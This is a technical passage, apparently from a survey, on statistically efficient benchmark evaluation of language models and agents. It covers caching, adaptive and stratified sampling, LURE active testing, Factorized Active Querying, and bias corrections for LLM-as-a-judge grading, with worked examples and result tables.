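Splitting models by accuracy is a severe test, because no reference model is close to the best targets. Most evaluators, however, have results for a system released a few weeks or months earlier. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied such a case at Meta, an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its developers kept changing its models, prompts and tools, and one run of its 519-question benchmark took about three hours.

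She and Lin had 574 runs from 52 days. They learned from the 287 runs in the first 28 days and tested on the 287 runs that followed. They compared random sampling with three ways of using the earlier runs:

- Caching reuses old results. If a question almost always passed or almost always failed over the previous week, its usual result counts as the new one, and the agent runs only on the other questions.
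- A fixed subset spreads the questions over the range of difficulty. The method sorts the questions by difficulty, cuts the list into as many groups as there are questions to run, and takes the middle question from each. The version below then blends the results with item response theory, as *tinyBenchmarks* does.
- Adaptive testing picks each next question according to the answers so far, choosing the one whose result is most informative about the agent's ability. Item response theory then predicts the rest.

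The average errors, in points, were:

| Share of questions run | Random sample | Caching | Fixed subset | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% | 2.94 | 7.36 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| About 38% | 1.79 | 4.62 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| About 58% | 1.18 | 2.48 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

A version of adaptive testing that modelled the agent as having several abilities did better still, with errors of 1.97 points at 20% and 1.03 at 38%. These prediction-only estimates were more accurate than the random sample, even though the test runs came later than the runs used to fit the model. The result probably differs from Zhang and colleagues' because every run came from one agent, which was already mature and changed little from day to day.

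Caching did much worse than the random sample. Rounding is probably part of the reason, since a question that passes 75% of the time counts as a certain pass, which adds a quarter of a question to the expected score. Old results also go out of date. In the strictest setting, the method reused a result only if it had been the same every time in the previous week, which was the case for about 95 questions. The error was still 0.81 points, or about four questions. A random sample of 400 questions, slightly fewer than the agent ran with caching, had an error of 0.69 points.

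The caching errors were similar from run to run, so the method still ranked runs well. With 79% of the questions run, its rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.996, compared with 0.989 for the random sample of 400. An evaluator who also wants the score could use each question's unrounded past pass rate as a prediction and correct the predictions using a random sample. She and Lin did not test this.

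They put the fixed subset into use because it needs no new calculations during a run and lets developers compare the same questions each time. To test how well it worked on other agents, they applied it unchanged to 299 runs of five other agent families, with different tools, frameworks and models. With 200 questions, its average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for a random sample and 1.40 on the original agent. With the families pooled, it beat random sampling at 11 of the 12 sample sizes, though not at every size within each family. A 200-question subset based on a single day of earlier runs (14 runs) had an error of 1.41 points, almost the same as the 1.40 for one based on all 287.

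This is good evidence that the order of difficulty can be stable across related agents, but it comes from one company and one benchmark. The subset also wasn't chosen at random, so there is no guarantee that it would work for an agent with very different strengths. Picking a random question from each group instead of the middle one would make the weighted average unbiased for any agent and still cover the range of difficulty.

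### When the old records have gaps

All these methods need earlier results on the same items, but public records often have large gaps. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, examined a shared store of results for 165 models on 36 benchmarks. Only 15% of possible model-benchmark pairs had results, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common.

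Their method compares models by the text of their answers. It converts each question and each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two models count as similar if they give similar answers to similar questions, even if they never answered the same question. From these similarities, it places each model in a space with few dimensions. It then predicts the target's score on a task from the known scores of nearby models.

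Helm and colleagues tested this on two collections in which the full results were available, hiding some of them to imitate the gaps. HELM has 18 tasks and 93 models, and Every Eval Ever, the shared store, supplied 16 tasks and 45 models. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | HELM, 1 answer per task | HELM, 8 answers | Every Eval Ever, 1 answer | Every Eval Ever, 8 answers |
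|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the sample | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| Item response theory | 34.8 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Similarity of answers | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Ensemble | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

With one answer per task, the sample mean is nearly useless and the similarity method is much more accurate. On Every Eval Ever, the similarity method was more accurate with one answer than the sample mean was with eight. On HELM, the sample mean was the more accurate of the two once there were eight answers, because its error had fallen by 20 points and the similarity method's by only 3. Prediction-only estimates typically improve this slowly, which would matter more with the 50 or 100 labels in the earlier examples.

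The proof that the method needs few answers assumes that the target and reference models are random draws from the same population, so it doesn't cover a new model that is stronger than the rest. The method also predicts one score for a whole task. Using that score as the prediction for every item in the task would leave the sample mean unchanged, because the prediction is constant. The method could improve a corrected estimate only on a benchmark made of several tasks, by predicting which ones are harder for the target.

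### Checks an evaluator can run

An evaluator can find out in advance how much old records are likely to help, using only results already on file:

1. Sort the reference models by release date and set aside the newest ones, perhaps ten, as stand-in targets.
2. Build the predictions from the older models only, including any choice of penalty or type of predictor.
3. For each stand-in, draw a few hundred random samples of the planned size from its recorded outcomes, and compute both the sample mean and the corrected estimate each time.
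4. Compare both with the stand-in's known full score.
5. Repeat with earlier cut-off dates, to see whether the gain is steady.

Suppose the sample mean's typical error in this backtest is 4.6 points with 100 labels and the corrected estimate's is 4.0. The variance ratio is (4.0/4.6)², or 0.76, so the predictions reduce the error about as much as 32 extra labels would. That gain justifies using free records, but not the cost of running dozens of old models on a new benchmark. The error on the unlabelled items alone is also worth recording, for the reason Krumdick and colleagues give.

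Splitting the models by release date is better than splitting them by accuracy, because the evaluator knows the new model's date but not its score. A date split can still overstate how well the method works, since the new model may improve on earlier ones by more than any model in the records did. Repeating the test with Zhang and colleagues' split, which uses the weaker half of the models as references and the top 30% as targets, shows roughly how large the error could then be.

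The labelled sample gives direct evidence of how useful the predictions are for the new model, through the correlation ρ between predictions and outcomes. The average error of the predictions is less important, because the correction removes it. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of ρ. If 50 labels give a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68, so combining those labels with the predictions could give the same precision as anywhere from 54 to 94 labels used without predictions. The predictions also have to come from outside the sample or from cross-fitting, because an overfitted regression would make the correlation look too high.

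Disagreement between predictors is another sign that a prediction may be wrong, and checking for it requires no labels. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts models' scores on 133 benchmarks, combines this disagreement with features of the benchmark and the model to estimate how reliable a prediction is. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is right, because predictors that learned from the same reference models can all be wrong in the same way.

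If the correlation looks weak, the evaluator can fall back on the plain sample mean. Estimating the weight λ from the labels makes this shift gradual, but the estimate can be too unstable when there are few labels, as Eyre and Madras found. It is safer to take λ from the stand-in models in the backtest and fix it before drawing the sample. A cautious value does little harm if the old records turn out to be less useful than expected.

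What the evaluator must not do is calculate both estimates and report the more pleasing one, which would bias the result.

An evaluator who uses the same benchmark repeatedly should occasionally run all of it to check the estimates, as She and Lin recommend. They also advise refitting after any material change to the model, prompts or tools. A full run also adds a complete record of a recent model, which will probably resemble the next model more closely than the older models on record do.

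## Choosing informative items and correcting for the choice

A simple random sample includes many items whose outcomes are easy to predict. If every reference model solved an item, the target model probably will too, so the evaluator learns little from running that item. Labelling more of the uncertain items can make the estimate more precise without biasing it, as long as the evaluator still draws items at random and knows each item's selection probability.

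### Weighting by selection probability

Suppose a benchmark of 10,000 items is half hard and half easy. The target model solves 50% of the hard items and 98% of the easy ones, so its accuracy is 74%. An evaluator labels 78 hard items and 22 easy ones. The expected unweighted mean of these 100 outcomes is 0.78 × 50% + 0.22 × 98% ≈ 60.6%, more than 13 points too low. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not reduce this bias.

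The repair is to divide each outcome by the item's selection probability πᵢ:

estimate = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ over the labelled items

Here πᵢ is 78/5,000 for a hard item and 22/5,000 for an easy one, so each labelled hard item represents about 64 items and each labelled easy one about 227. If the model solves 39 of the labelled hard items and 21 of the labelled easy ones, the estimate is (39 × 64.1 + 21 × 227.3) / 10,000, or 72.7%.

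The proof that this is unbiased follows the one for the plain mean. Item i lands in the sample in a share πᵢ of draws and then contributes yᵢ/(Nπᵢ), so

average of the estimate = (1/N) Σ πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = (1/N) Σ yᵢ = θ

Dividing each sampled item's score by its chance of selection works only if every item has a nonzero chance. This is inverse-probability weighting, also called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. When every item has the same chance n/N, the estimate is the plain mean of the sampled scores.

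Predictions fit in as before, with the weights applied to their errors:

corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ pᵢ over all items + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)/πᵢ over the labelled items

This solves the earlier problem with quick and slow items. The predictions averaged 60%, but they were 15 points too low on the 8,000 quick items and 10 points too high on the 2,000 slow ones. If the evaluator labels 90 quick items and 10 slow ones, the weighted errors average 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 points. Adding this correction to the 60% gives an estimate that averages 70%, the true accuracy.

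### How many labels each group should get

Dividing the items into groups, or strata, and drawing a simple random sample from each is called stratified sampling. Suppose group h makes up a share W_h of the benchmark, has outcomes with standard deviation σ_h, and gets n_h labels. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark,

variance = Σ W_h² σ_h² / n_h

One more label in group h lowers the variance by about W_h²σ_h²/n_h². If this reduction is larger in one group than in another, moving a label to the first group helps, so the best allocation makes the reduction equal across groups. That happens when n_h is proportional to W_h × σ_h, a rule called Neyman allocation. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.14, so the hard half should get 0.5/0.64, or 78%, of the labels.

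| 100 labels | Hard / easy items | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 50 / 50, by chance | 4.4 points | 100 |
| Proportional allocation | 50 / 50 | 3.7 | 143 |
| Neyman allocation | 78 / 22 | 3.2 | 188 |

Neyman allocation gives 24% less variance than proportional allocation, which gives 30% less than the simple random sample. The 30% reduction doesn't require giving some items a higher chance of being labelled than others. An evaluator could get it from a simple random sample by using 50% and 98% as the predictions in a corrected estimate.

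The extra 24% depends on the model being almost certain to solve the easy items. If it solved 80% of them instead of 98%, the standard deviations would be 0.5 for the hard half and 0.4 for the easy half, and Neyman allocation would cut the variance by only 1%. Choosing items unequally therefore helps mainly when the evaluator can identify many items that the model will almost surely solve or almost surely fail.

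Items also differ in cost. When the budget is a fixed amount of money, the best n_h is proportional to W_h × σ_h divided by the square root of the cost per item. If the hard items cost four times as much to run as the others, their share of the labels falls from 78% to 64%.

### Wrong guesses and tiny probabilities

The evaluator has to guess the standard deviations before seeing the outcomes. Suppose the evaluator expects the target model to solve 98% of the easy half, but it solves only 70%. The weighted estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is 5.6 points, compared with 4.9 for a simple random sample, because the easy half got only 22 labels and the hard half got 78.

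The problems get worse if selection probabilities vary by item and some are tiny. In a sample of 100 from 10,000 items, a label with the usual 1% chance of selection moves the estimate by at most 1 point, but one with a chance of 1 in 10,000 can move it by 100 points. Suppose 500 items have that tiny chance and the model solves them all, which contributes 5 points to its true score. About 95% of samples contain none of these items, and their estimates are 5 points too low on average. Most of the other samples contain one, and their estimates are about 95 points too high. These errors cancel over many samples, but the estimate from a single sample is almost never correct. The usual error bars don't reveal the problem, since most samples contain no such item.

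Predictions reduce the danger, because the weight then multiplies only the prediction's error. If the prediction for one of these items is 99%, the estimate moves by 1 point when the model solves it and by 99 points when the model fails it.

The usual safeguard is uniform mixing. With N items, an evaluator drawing one at a time picks item i with chance

qᵢ = τ/N + (1 − τ) × (preferred chance)

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. Every item then keeps at least τ times the chance it would have in a uniform draw, so no label can count more than 1/τ times as much as usual. The insurance is cheap. With τ = 0.2, the split in the example moves from 78/22 to about 72/28, which raises the variance by under 2% if the guess was right. If the model solves only 70% of the easy half, mixing lowers the standard error from 5.6 points to 5.3.

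### Active testing and the LURE estimator

Evaluators can also learn which items are informative while they test. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed this idea in *Active Testing* for image classifiers and other small models. A second model, the surrogate, estimates the target model's expected loss on each unlabelled item (for example, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). The evaluator draws the next item at random, with probability proportional to its expected loss. After each label, the evaluator can retrain the surrogate and recalculate the probabilities.

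This makes the overall selection probability πᵢ hard to compute, since it depends on every path the sampling might have taken. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, needs only the chance at the moment of each draw. After m − 1 draws, the evaluator knows m − 1 outcomes for certain. Let q_m be the chance with which draw m picked its item from those remaining, and let y_m be that item's outcome. Then

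A_m = (1/N) × (sum of the m − 1 known outcomes + y_m/q_m)

is an unbiased estimate of the full score, because y_m/q_m averages to the total of all the remaining outcomes. Any average of A₁ to A_n with weights fixed in advance is unbiased too. LURE gives later ones more weight, because more of their total is known. Collecting the terms for each outcome gives

estimate = (1/n) Σ v_m y_m

v_m = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

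If every remaining item is equally likely at each draw, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the plain mean. With 100 draws from a benchmark of 10,000 items, the first item drawn gets a weight of 0.505 if it had twice the uniform chance of being picked, and 1.99 if it had half the uniform chance.

Kossen and colleagues tried active testing on image classifiers trained on full-sized datasets, giving every item a minimum chance of selection. To match the precision of random sampling, active testing needed roughly a quarter as many labels on the simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. When a standard neural network trained on only 250 images served as its own surrogate, active testing did worse than random sampling, probably because the network was overconfident and its confident mistakes had little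 chance of selection. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, worked better as the surrogate because it made different mistakes.

### Active testing for language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of computation when the surrogate is a language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead give the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and then leave it unchanged, so it processes each item only once. The surrogate can also be much smaller than the target model. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 worked well for choosing items to test the 70-billion-parameter version.

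On four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, LURE's median squared error was on average 32% lower than random sampling's with up to 400 labels. Random sampling would need about 1.5 times as many labels to match this. On MMLU, where the models made more mistakes, LURE did better than random sampling in most cases but not in the hardest setting.

The surrogate's uncertainty alone was enough to choose items well, so the target model had to run only on the sampled items. When the correct answers were already available, as they are for most benchmarks, the evaluator could also choose items using the surrogate's loss on those answers. This beat random sampling on three of the four tasks and roughly matched it on the fourth.

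A better surrogate can make the estimate worse. LURE did badly on the film reviews when the 70-billion-parameter model was both surrogate and target. Of the 45 items with the highest losses, 75% were mislabelled. A strong surrogate is confident about mislabelled items and gives them little chance of selection, so when one is selected, its large loss gets a large weight. Removing the 136 items with the highest losses, two thirds of them mislabelled, fixed the problem.

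Berrada and colleagues measured the logarithmic loss, which grows without limit as the probability a model gives the right answer approaches zero. A few confident mistakes can make up much of the total, so finding them helps a lot. Accuracy counts every mistake the same, which leaves less to gain from choosing items. That may partly explain why Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found LURE no better than random sampling when models wrote out their answers. They attribute this to LURE's individual weights, which magnify every disagreement between surrogate and target.

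They returned to stratified sampling, in which all labelled items in a group have the same weight:

1. A smaller model answers each question ten times.
2. The method groups answers with the same meaning and measures how varied they are (the semantic entropy).
3. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest go into four equal strata by semantic entropy.
4. In each stratum, p_h is the average share of the ten answers that fall in the most common group. The stratum gets labels in proportion to N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75), where N_h is its number of items.
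5. The evaluator draws a simple random sample in each stratum and weights its mean by the stratum's size.

The square root replaces the unknown standard deviation in Neyman's rule. It is a guess based on how consistent a small model's answers are, and the model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. The 0.75 limits the effect of a bad guess. Since the square root is at most 0.5, no stratum can be labelled at more than 1.25/0.75, or 1.67, times the rate of another. In the example with hard and easy halves, this formula would split the labels 58/42 and cut the variance by 11% instead of 24%.

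The table shows how many labels each method needed for the same mean squared error:

| Benchmark | Surrogate → target | Random sample | Stratified method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-3.5 4B → 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3.5 2B → 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano → GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen-3-VL 2B → 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

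The average saving was 23%. Every surrogate came from the same family as its target, so the saving might be smaller for a target with no closely related surrogate.

A further test on MMLU-Redux separated the effects of grouping and allocation, and each supplied about half of the gain. Averaged over five sample sizes, the mean squared error was 91% of random sampling's with proportional allocation, 84% with Liu and colleagues' rule, and 83% with Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations. The small differences are uncertain. At 100 labels, Liu and colleagues' rule beat the true Neyman allocation by 5 points, which should be possible only through rounding and simulation noise.

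### Factorized Active Querying

Wu and colleagues combine old records, unequal selection and a correction in a method called Factorized Active Querying. It chooses each item based on the results of the previous ones.

1. Fit a factor model to the reference models' outcomes. It describes each model and each item with a short list of numbers, or factors. The chance that a model solves an item depends on how well the two lists match. This resembles item response theory with several abilities.
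2. Start the target model at the average of the reference models' factors, with a range of uncertainty taken from how much those factors vary.
3. Predict the target's chance pᵢ of solving every item, and turn the predictions into selection chances qᵢ.
4. Draw one item, run the target model on it and record the outcome y.
5. Compute an estimate from this draw alone: mean prediction + (y − pᵢ)/(N qᵢ).
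6. Update the target's factors. If the model solves an item that it seemed likely to fail, its factors move so that predictions for similar items rise.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the budget runs out, then average the estimates from all the draws.

Suppose the mean prediction is 60%, and the method draws an item with a prediction of 50% that was 1.5 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling. The estimate from that draw is 60 + 50/1.5 = 93% if the model solves the item and 60 − 50/1.5 = 27% if it doesn't. An estimate from a single draw is very noisy, but averaging hundreds of them gives a precise one.

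The selection chances in step 3 come from two rules. The first weights items in proportion to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), which is Neyman's rule applied to single items. Wu and colleagues prove that this minimises the variance if the predictions pᵢ are right. The second favours items whose outcomes would be most informative about the overall score under the factor model. The method starts with the second rule and shifts to the first as the target's factors become clearer. It also keeps the early chances close to equal and mixes in a uniform share τ throughout. In tuning, τ = 0.05 was a reliable default.

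The method needs no cross-fitting, even though it fits its predictions to the labels. Each prediction and each selection probability is fixed before the draw that uses it, so the estimate from each draw has expected value θ, and so does the mean of these estimates. This holds even if the factor model is badly wrong.

The method draws items with replacement, so the same item can come up twice. Wu and colleagues tried setting the probability of drawing a used item again to zero but left the formula unchanged, so it divided by the wrong probabilities. At medium and large budgets, the intervals then covered the true score much less often than they should. LURE samples without replacement correctly by adding the known outcomes and dividing each new outcome by the item's probability of being drawn from the remaining items.

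### How well Factorized Active Querying worked

Wu and colleagues sorted about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard by release date. The earliest 2,200 supplied the historical records, and the next 2,200 were the test models. They used two sets of items, MMLU-Pro with 12,032 questions and a pool of five other benchmarks with 9,574. For each test model, they made 100 runs at each sample size, from 2.5% to 25% of the items.

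With complete records, the effective sample size was 4 to 5 times that of uniform sampling and 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best competing method. The competing methods used each item's average result across the reference models. The researchers picked the best of these methods for each budget after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in the competing methods' favour.

The comparison with uniform sampling may overstate the gain. Wu and colleagues describe uniform sampling as the weighted estimate with every prediction set to zero and every item labelled by an independent coin flip with chance n/N. The number of labels then varies from draw to draw, and the estimate rises and falls with it. Even a model that solves everything would get estimates that scatter around 100%. The variances are

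zero-prediction estimate: (1 − n/N) × θ/n

plain sample mean: (1 − n/N) × θ(1 − θ)/n

For a model with 70% accuracy and 100 labels, the standard errors are 8.3 and 4.6 points. If the researchers calculated the baseline's variance this way, their reported gains would need to be multiplied by 1 − θ to give the gains over the sample mean. A fivefold gain would become threefold for a model with 40% accuracy and 1.5-fold for one with 70%. The paper doesn't give the formula for the baseline's variance, so this correction may not be needed. The figure of 1.8 to 2.4 doesn't depend on the uniform baseline.

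Coverage was close to the intended 95% and fell short by less than 1 point at the smallest budgets. Across individual models at a budget of 7.5%, coverage showed no trend with release date or accuracy, so the intervals stayed reliable for newer models even though the item factors came from older ones.

The precision depended more on the records. At a 7.5% budget, the effective sample size was 5.4 times the uniform baseline's for the quarter of test models whose outcomes the factor model predicted best, and 2.6 times for the quarter it predicted worst. Further tests on the pool of five benchmarks damaged the records on purpose. The multiples below are again relative to the uniform baseline:

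| Change to the records | Budget 2.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | Best competitor, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest half of the reference models removed | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| All Qwen2.5 and QwQ models removed, tested on that family | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 5% of outcomes flipped at random | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

With only 0.1% of the historical outcomes available, the method kept a small lead at most budgets and lost it at the two largest.

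For a benchmark with no records, the researchers gave each question a weighted average of the item factors of the eight MMLU-Pro questions with the most similar text. On GPQA, the gain was at most 1.32 times. If the comparison is with the same zero-prediction baseline, the plain sample mean would gain more than that for any model scoring above 25%, which is what guessing achieves on GPQA's four-choice questions.

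Another comparison kept the factor model but replaced the selection method with an older procedure, which goes through the items in a fixed order and decides at random whether to label each one. Factorized Active Querying gave narrower intervals when the budget was below about 10% of the items, and the older procedure did better at larger budgets. The older procedure never labels an item twice, and its best settings kept the items' chances of selection closer to equal.

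### Prediction-Powered Active Testing

The corrected estimate can also use LURE's weights. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues apply LURE to what is left of each outcome after an adjustment for its prediction:

yᵢ − λ(pᵢ − mean prediction)

As before, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary LURE.

The correction makes the best probability of drawing an item proportional to the size of its remainder, rather than to its loss as it would be without predictions. If y is a loss with a low average and λ is 1, the remainder is close to the prediction's error, so the best items to label are those whose predictions are likely to be furthest off. Items with large losses that the evaluator can predict accurately no longer need many labels.

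For accuracy, the large mean prediction makes this rule less precise. An evaluator can add the mean prediction separately, as in the corrected formula at the start of this section, which leaves only the prediction error to estimate. If the predictions are well calibrated, the expected squared error is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which gives the same √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) rule that Wu and colleagues use.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested their method on four tabular datasets and two image datasets, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. It had a lower median squared error than random sampling and ordinary LURE in almost every case, except on one image dataset, where λ = 1 did no better than random sampling. Ordinary LURE did worse than random sampling on both image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The researchers also swapped parts of the method one at a time and found that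 both the choice of items and the correction contributed to the gain. They did not test language models, so it is unclear how much the combination would help on a text benchmark.

### What the methods cost to use

All these methods are unbiased when the evaluator fixes λ and the rules in advance, but they differ in what they need before the first label:

| Method | Needed for every item beforehand | Target model runs only on sampled items? | Can the runs happen at the same time? |
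|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling (Liu and colleagues) | Ten answers from a small model | Yes | Yes |
| LURE with a fixed surrogate (Berrada and colleagues) | One pass of the surrogate | Yes, if only the surrogate guides the choice | Yes |
| Factorized Active Querying (Wu and colleagues) | Earlier models' outcomes, which may have gaps | Yes | No |
| Prediction-Powered Active Testing (Ashouritaklimi and colleagues) | The target's answer, a predicted label and a surrogate's estimate | No, in the version they tested | Only with a fixed surrogate and a fixed λ |

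Prediction-Powered Active Testing, as published, reduces grading but not model runs, because it scores the target model's answer to every item against a predicted label. An evaluator could avoid running the model on every item by using predictions from old records instead.

Running items one at a time is a serious drawback for slow benchmarks. If each task takes an agent an hour, 100 draws in sequence take more than four days, while a stratified sample could finish in an hour with enough machines. Wu and colleagues list drawing items in batches as future work. Their calculations take only about a minute or less for all 2,200 test models on one graphics processor.

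A method that chooses items adaptively for each target model also tests different models on different items, which loses most of the benefit of paired sampling. Liu and colleagues' strata depend only on the surrogate, so an evaluator can test several models on the same sample and compare them item by item. When neighbouring models on a leaderboard have similar scores, this paired comparison could matter more than a somewhat narrower interval for each score.

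Anyone who publishes item-level results from an unequal sample should also publish the selection probabilities. A reader who averaged the 100 outcomes in the first example without the weights would estimate about 61% for a model whose accuracy is 74%.

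## Automatic grades as the predictions

In the hospital example, the model has already replied to thousands of patients and only the doctor's time is scarce. An evaluator can have a language model grade every reply and use the grades, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as the predictions. Because the grader reads each reply, its grades can reflect a lucky success or a careless slip, which older models' records cannot. The doctor then grades a random sample of the replies, and the evaluator uses those labels to correct the automatic grades.

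### A bias that changes with the model

Suppose the grader passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the share of answers that pass is

g = 0.9θ + 0.2(1 − θ) = 0.2 + 0.7θ

A model with 70% accuracy gets a score of 69%, and one with 40% accuracy gets 48%. The grader's scores are too high below an accuracy of 66.7% and too low above it. A model with 95% accuracy, for example, scores 86.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general pattern, in which an imperfect grader overrates weak models and underrates strong ones.

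These scores still put the models in the right order, because the two pass rates are the same for every model. If the rates differ between models, the order can change. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves an extreme case for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the grader marks answers by comparing them with its own, and every model gets right all the questions the grader does, plus some more. The grader then ranks the models in exactly the reverse order, because it marks each of those extra right answers as wrong.

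### Two corrections

One option is the corrected estimate, with the automatic grades as the predictions. The other is to work backwards from the grader's error rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for this in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the grader passes a share r of right answers and a share w of wrong ones, solving the equation above for θ gives

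Rogan–Gladen estimate = (g − w) / (r − w)

With the known rates, this gives (0.69 − 0.2)/0.7 = 70% for the first model and (0.48 − 0.2)/0.7 = 40% for the second. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate r and w from the human labels. Suppose people grade 100 of the first model's 10,000 answers and find 74 right. The automatic grader passed 67 of those 74 and 5 of the 26 wrong ones, so it passed 72% of the sample, compared with 69% of all the answers.

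corrected estimate = 69 + (74 − 72) = 71%

Rogan–Gladen estimate = (0.69 − 0.192) / (0.905 − 0.192) = 69.8%

The second happens to be closer to the true 70% in this draw. Over many draws it is much less precise, and some algebra in Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why. Write J for the difference r − w between the two pass rates. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is then the same as

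sample mean + (1/J) × (share passed overall − share passed in the sample)

which is 74 − 3/0.713 = 69.8% again. This is the weighted estimate from earlier, with 1/J as the weight λ. For this grader, 1/J is about 1.43 and the best λ is 0.69. The Rogan–Gladen weight is more than twice the best one, which is too large to help, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate from the 100 human labels alone.

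### When the grader is barely better than chance

The best λ equals ρ²/J, where ρ is the correlation between the automatic grades and the true outcomes. The Rogan–Gladen weight is therefore 1/ρ² times too large. Putting it into the variance formula gives

variance of Rogan–Gladen = (1 − ρ²)/ρ² × variance of the plain sample mean

The formula beats plain human grading only if ρ² is above one half. When the grader is close to guessing, ρ² is close to zero and the variance explodes. These are the standard errors in points for the 70% model, with 100 human labels and 10,000 automatic grades:

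| Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Human labels alone | Corrected, best λ | Corrected, λ = 1 | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 10.7 |
| 70% | 50% | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 23 |
| 60% | 50% | 4.6 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 49 |

The last figure is only a rough guide, because the estimated J would be negative in nearly one sample in five, making the resulting estimate meaningless.

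Lee and colleagues, who recommend the formula, reach the same condition in a different way. If the grader is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers, it has to be correct on more than 85.4% of each before the formula can beat human grading with the same number of labels. At 90%, the formula beats human grading for models with accuracies between about 17% and 83%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the corrected estimate with λ = 1 always has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen, unless the grader is perfect. The same result follows from the weights. The best λ is the share of right answers among the passes minus the share among the fails, so it is at most 1, while Rogan–Gladen's weight, 1/J, is at least 1. So λ = 1 is nearer to the best weight than 1/J is. They also prove that for pass-or-fail grades, no standard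 large-sample method does better than the best λ.

They checked this in simulations with 2,000 items, accuracies from 10% to 90%, and graders that were right 60% to 80% of the time. Intervals were typically 35–55% narrower when the best λ was estimated from the data than when λ was set to 1. For the weakest grader, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times wider than those with the estimated λ.

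They then tested the estimators on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, using three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as graders, and the estimators used only 10% of the human votes. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for the win rate had average widths of 27–30 points with the estimated λ, 35–44 with λ = 1, and 76–96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. By the textbook formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval only about 24 to 26 points wide. The graders agreed so weakly with the voters (J was between 0.14 and 0.46) that even the best correction gained nothing over ignoring the graders.

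Lee and colleagues also tested Rogan–Gladen on Chatbot Arena and got 95% intervals just 18 to 27 points wide, which contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. Their six models ranged from Alpaca-13B to GPT-4, and each model's votes covered many opponents. Chen and colleagues chose closely matched pairs, with win rates between 45% and 52%. Weaker opponents probably made grading easier, and the larger pool of votes would have helped too.

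The formula also fails at the ends of the scale. If the share of passes is below w, the estimate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a paper had made a similar point. In a check on 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 wrongly labelled 3.2% of the different pairs similar, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever it labelled less than 3.2% of pairs similar. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that found only about a fifth of the faults in a company's customer-service agents. It flagged nothing in one batch, and dividing zero by a fifth still gives zero, so only human grading could show how many faults it had missed.

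### Error rates from another model

Rogan–Gladen's one advantage is that the evaluator could measure r and w once, on an old model's answers, and apply them to every new model without further human grading. Lee and colleagues argue for this kind of robustness. Suppose people graded the 40% model, whose score was 8 points too high, and the evaluator now wants to correct the 70% model's score of 69%. Subtracting the same 8 points gives 61%, which is 9 points too low, but the Rogan–Gladen formula gives exactly 70%.

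That works only if the grader treats both models' answers alike. A new model may write its wrong answers more persuasively, so that the grader passes 35% of them instead of 20%. Its score is then 73.5%, and the formula with the old rates gives 76.4%. More human grading of the old model would not reduce this error of 6.4 points. In general the error is

[θ × (change in r) + (1 − θ) × (change in w)] / J

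where J comes from the old model, so a weak grader magnifies any change.

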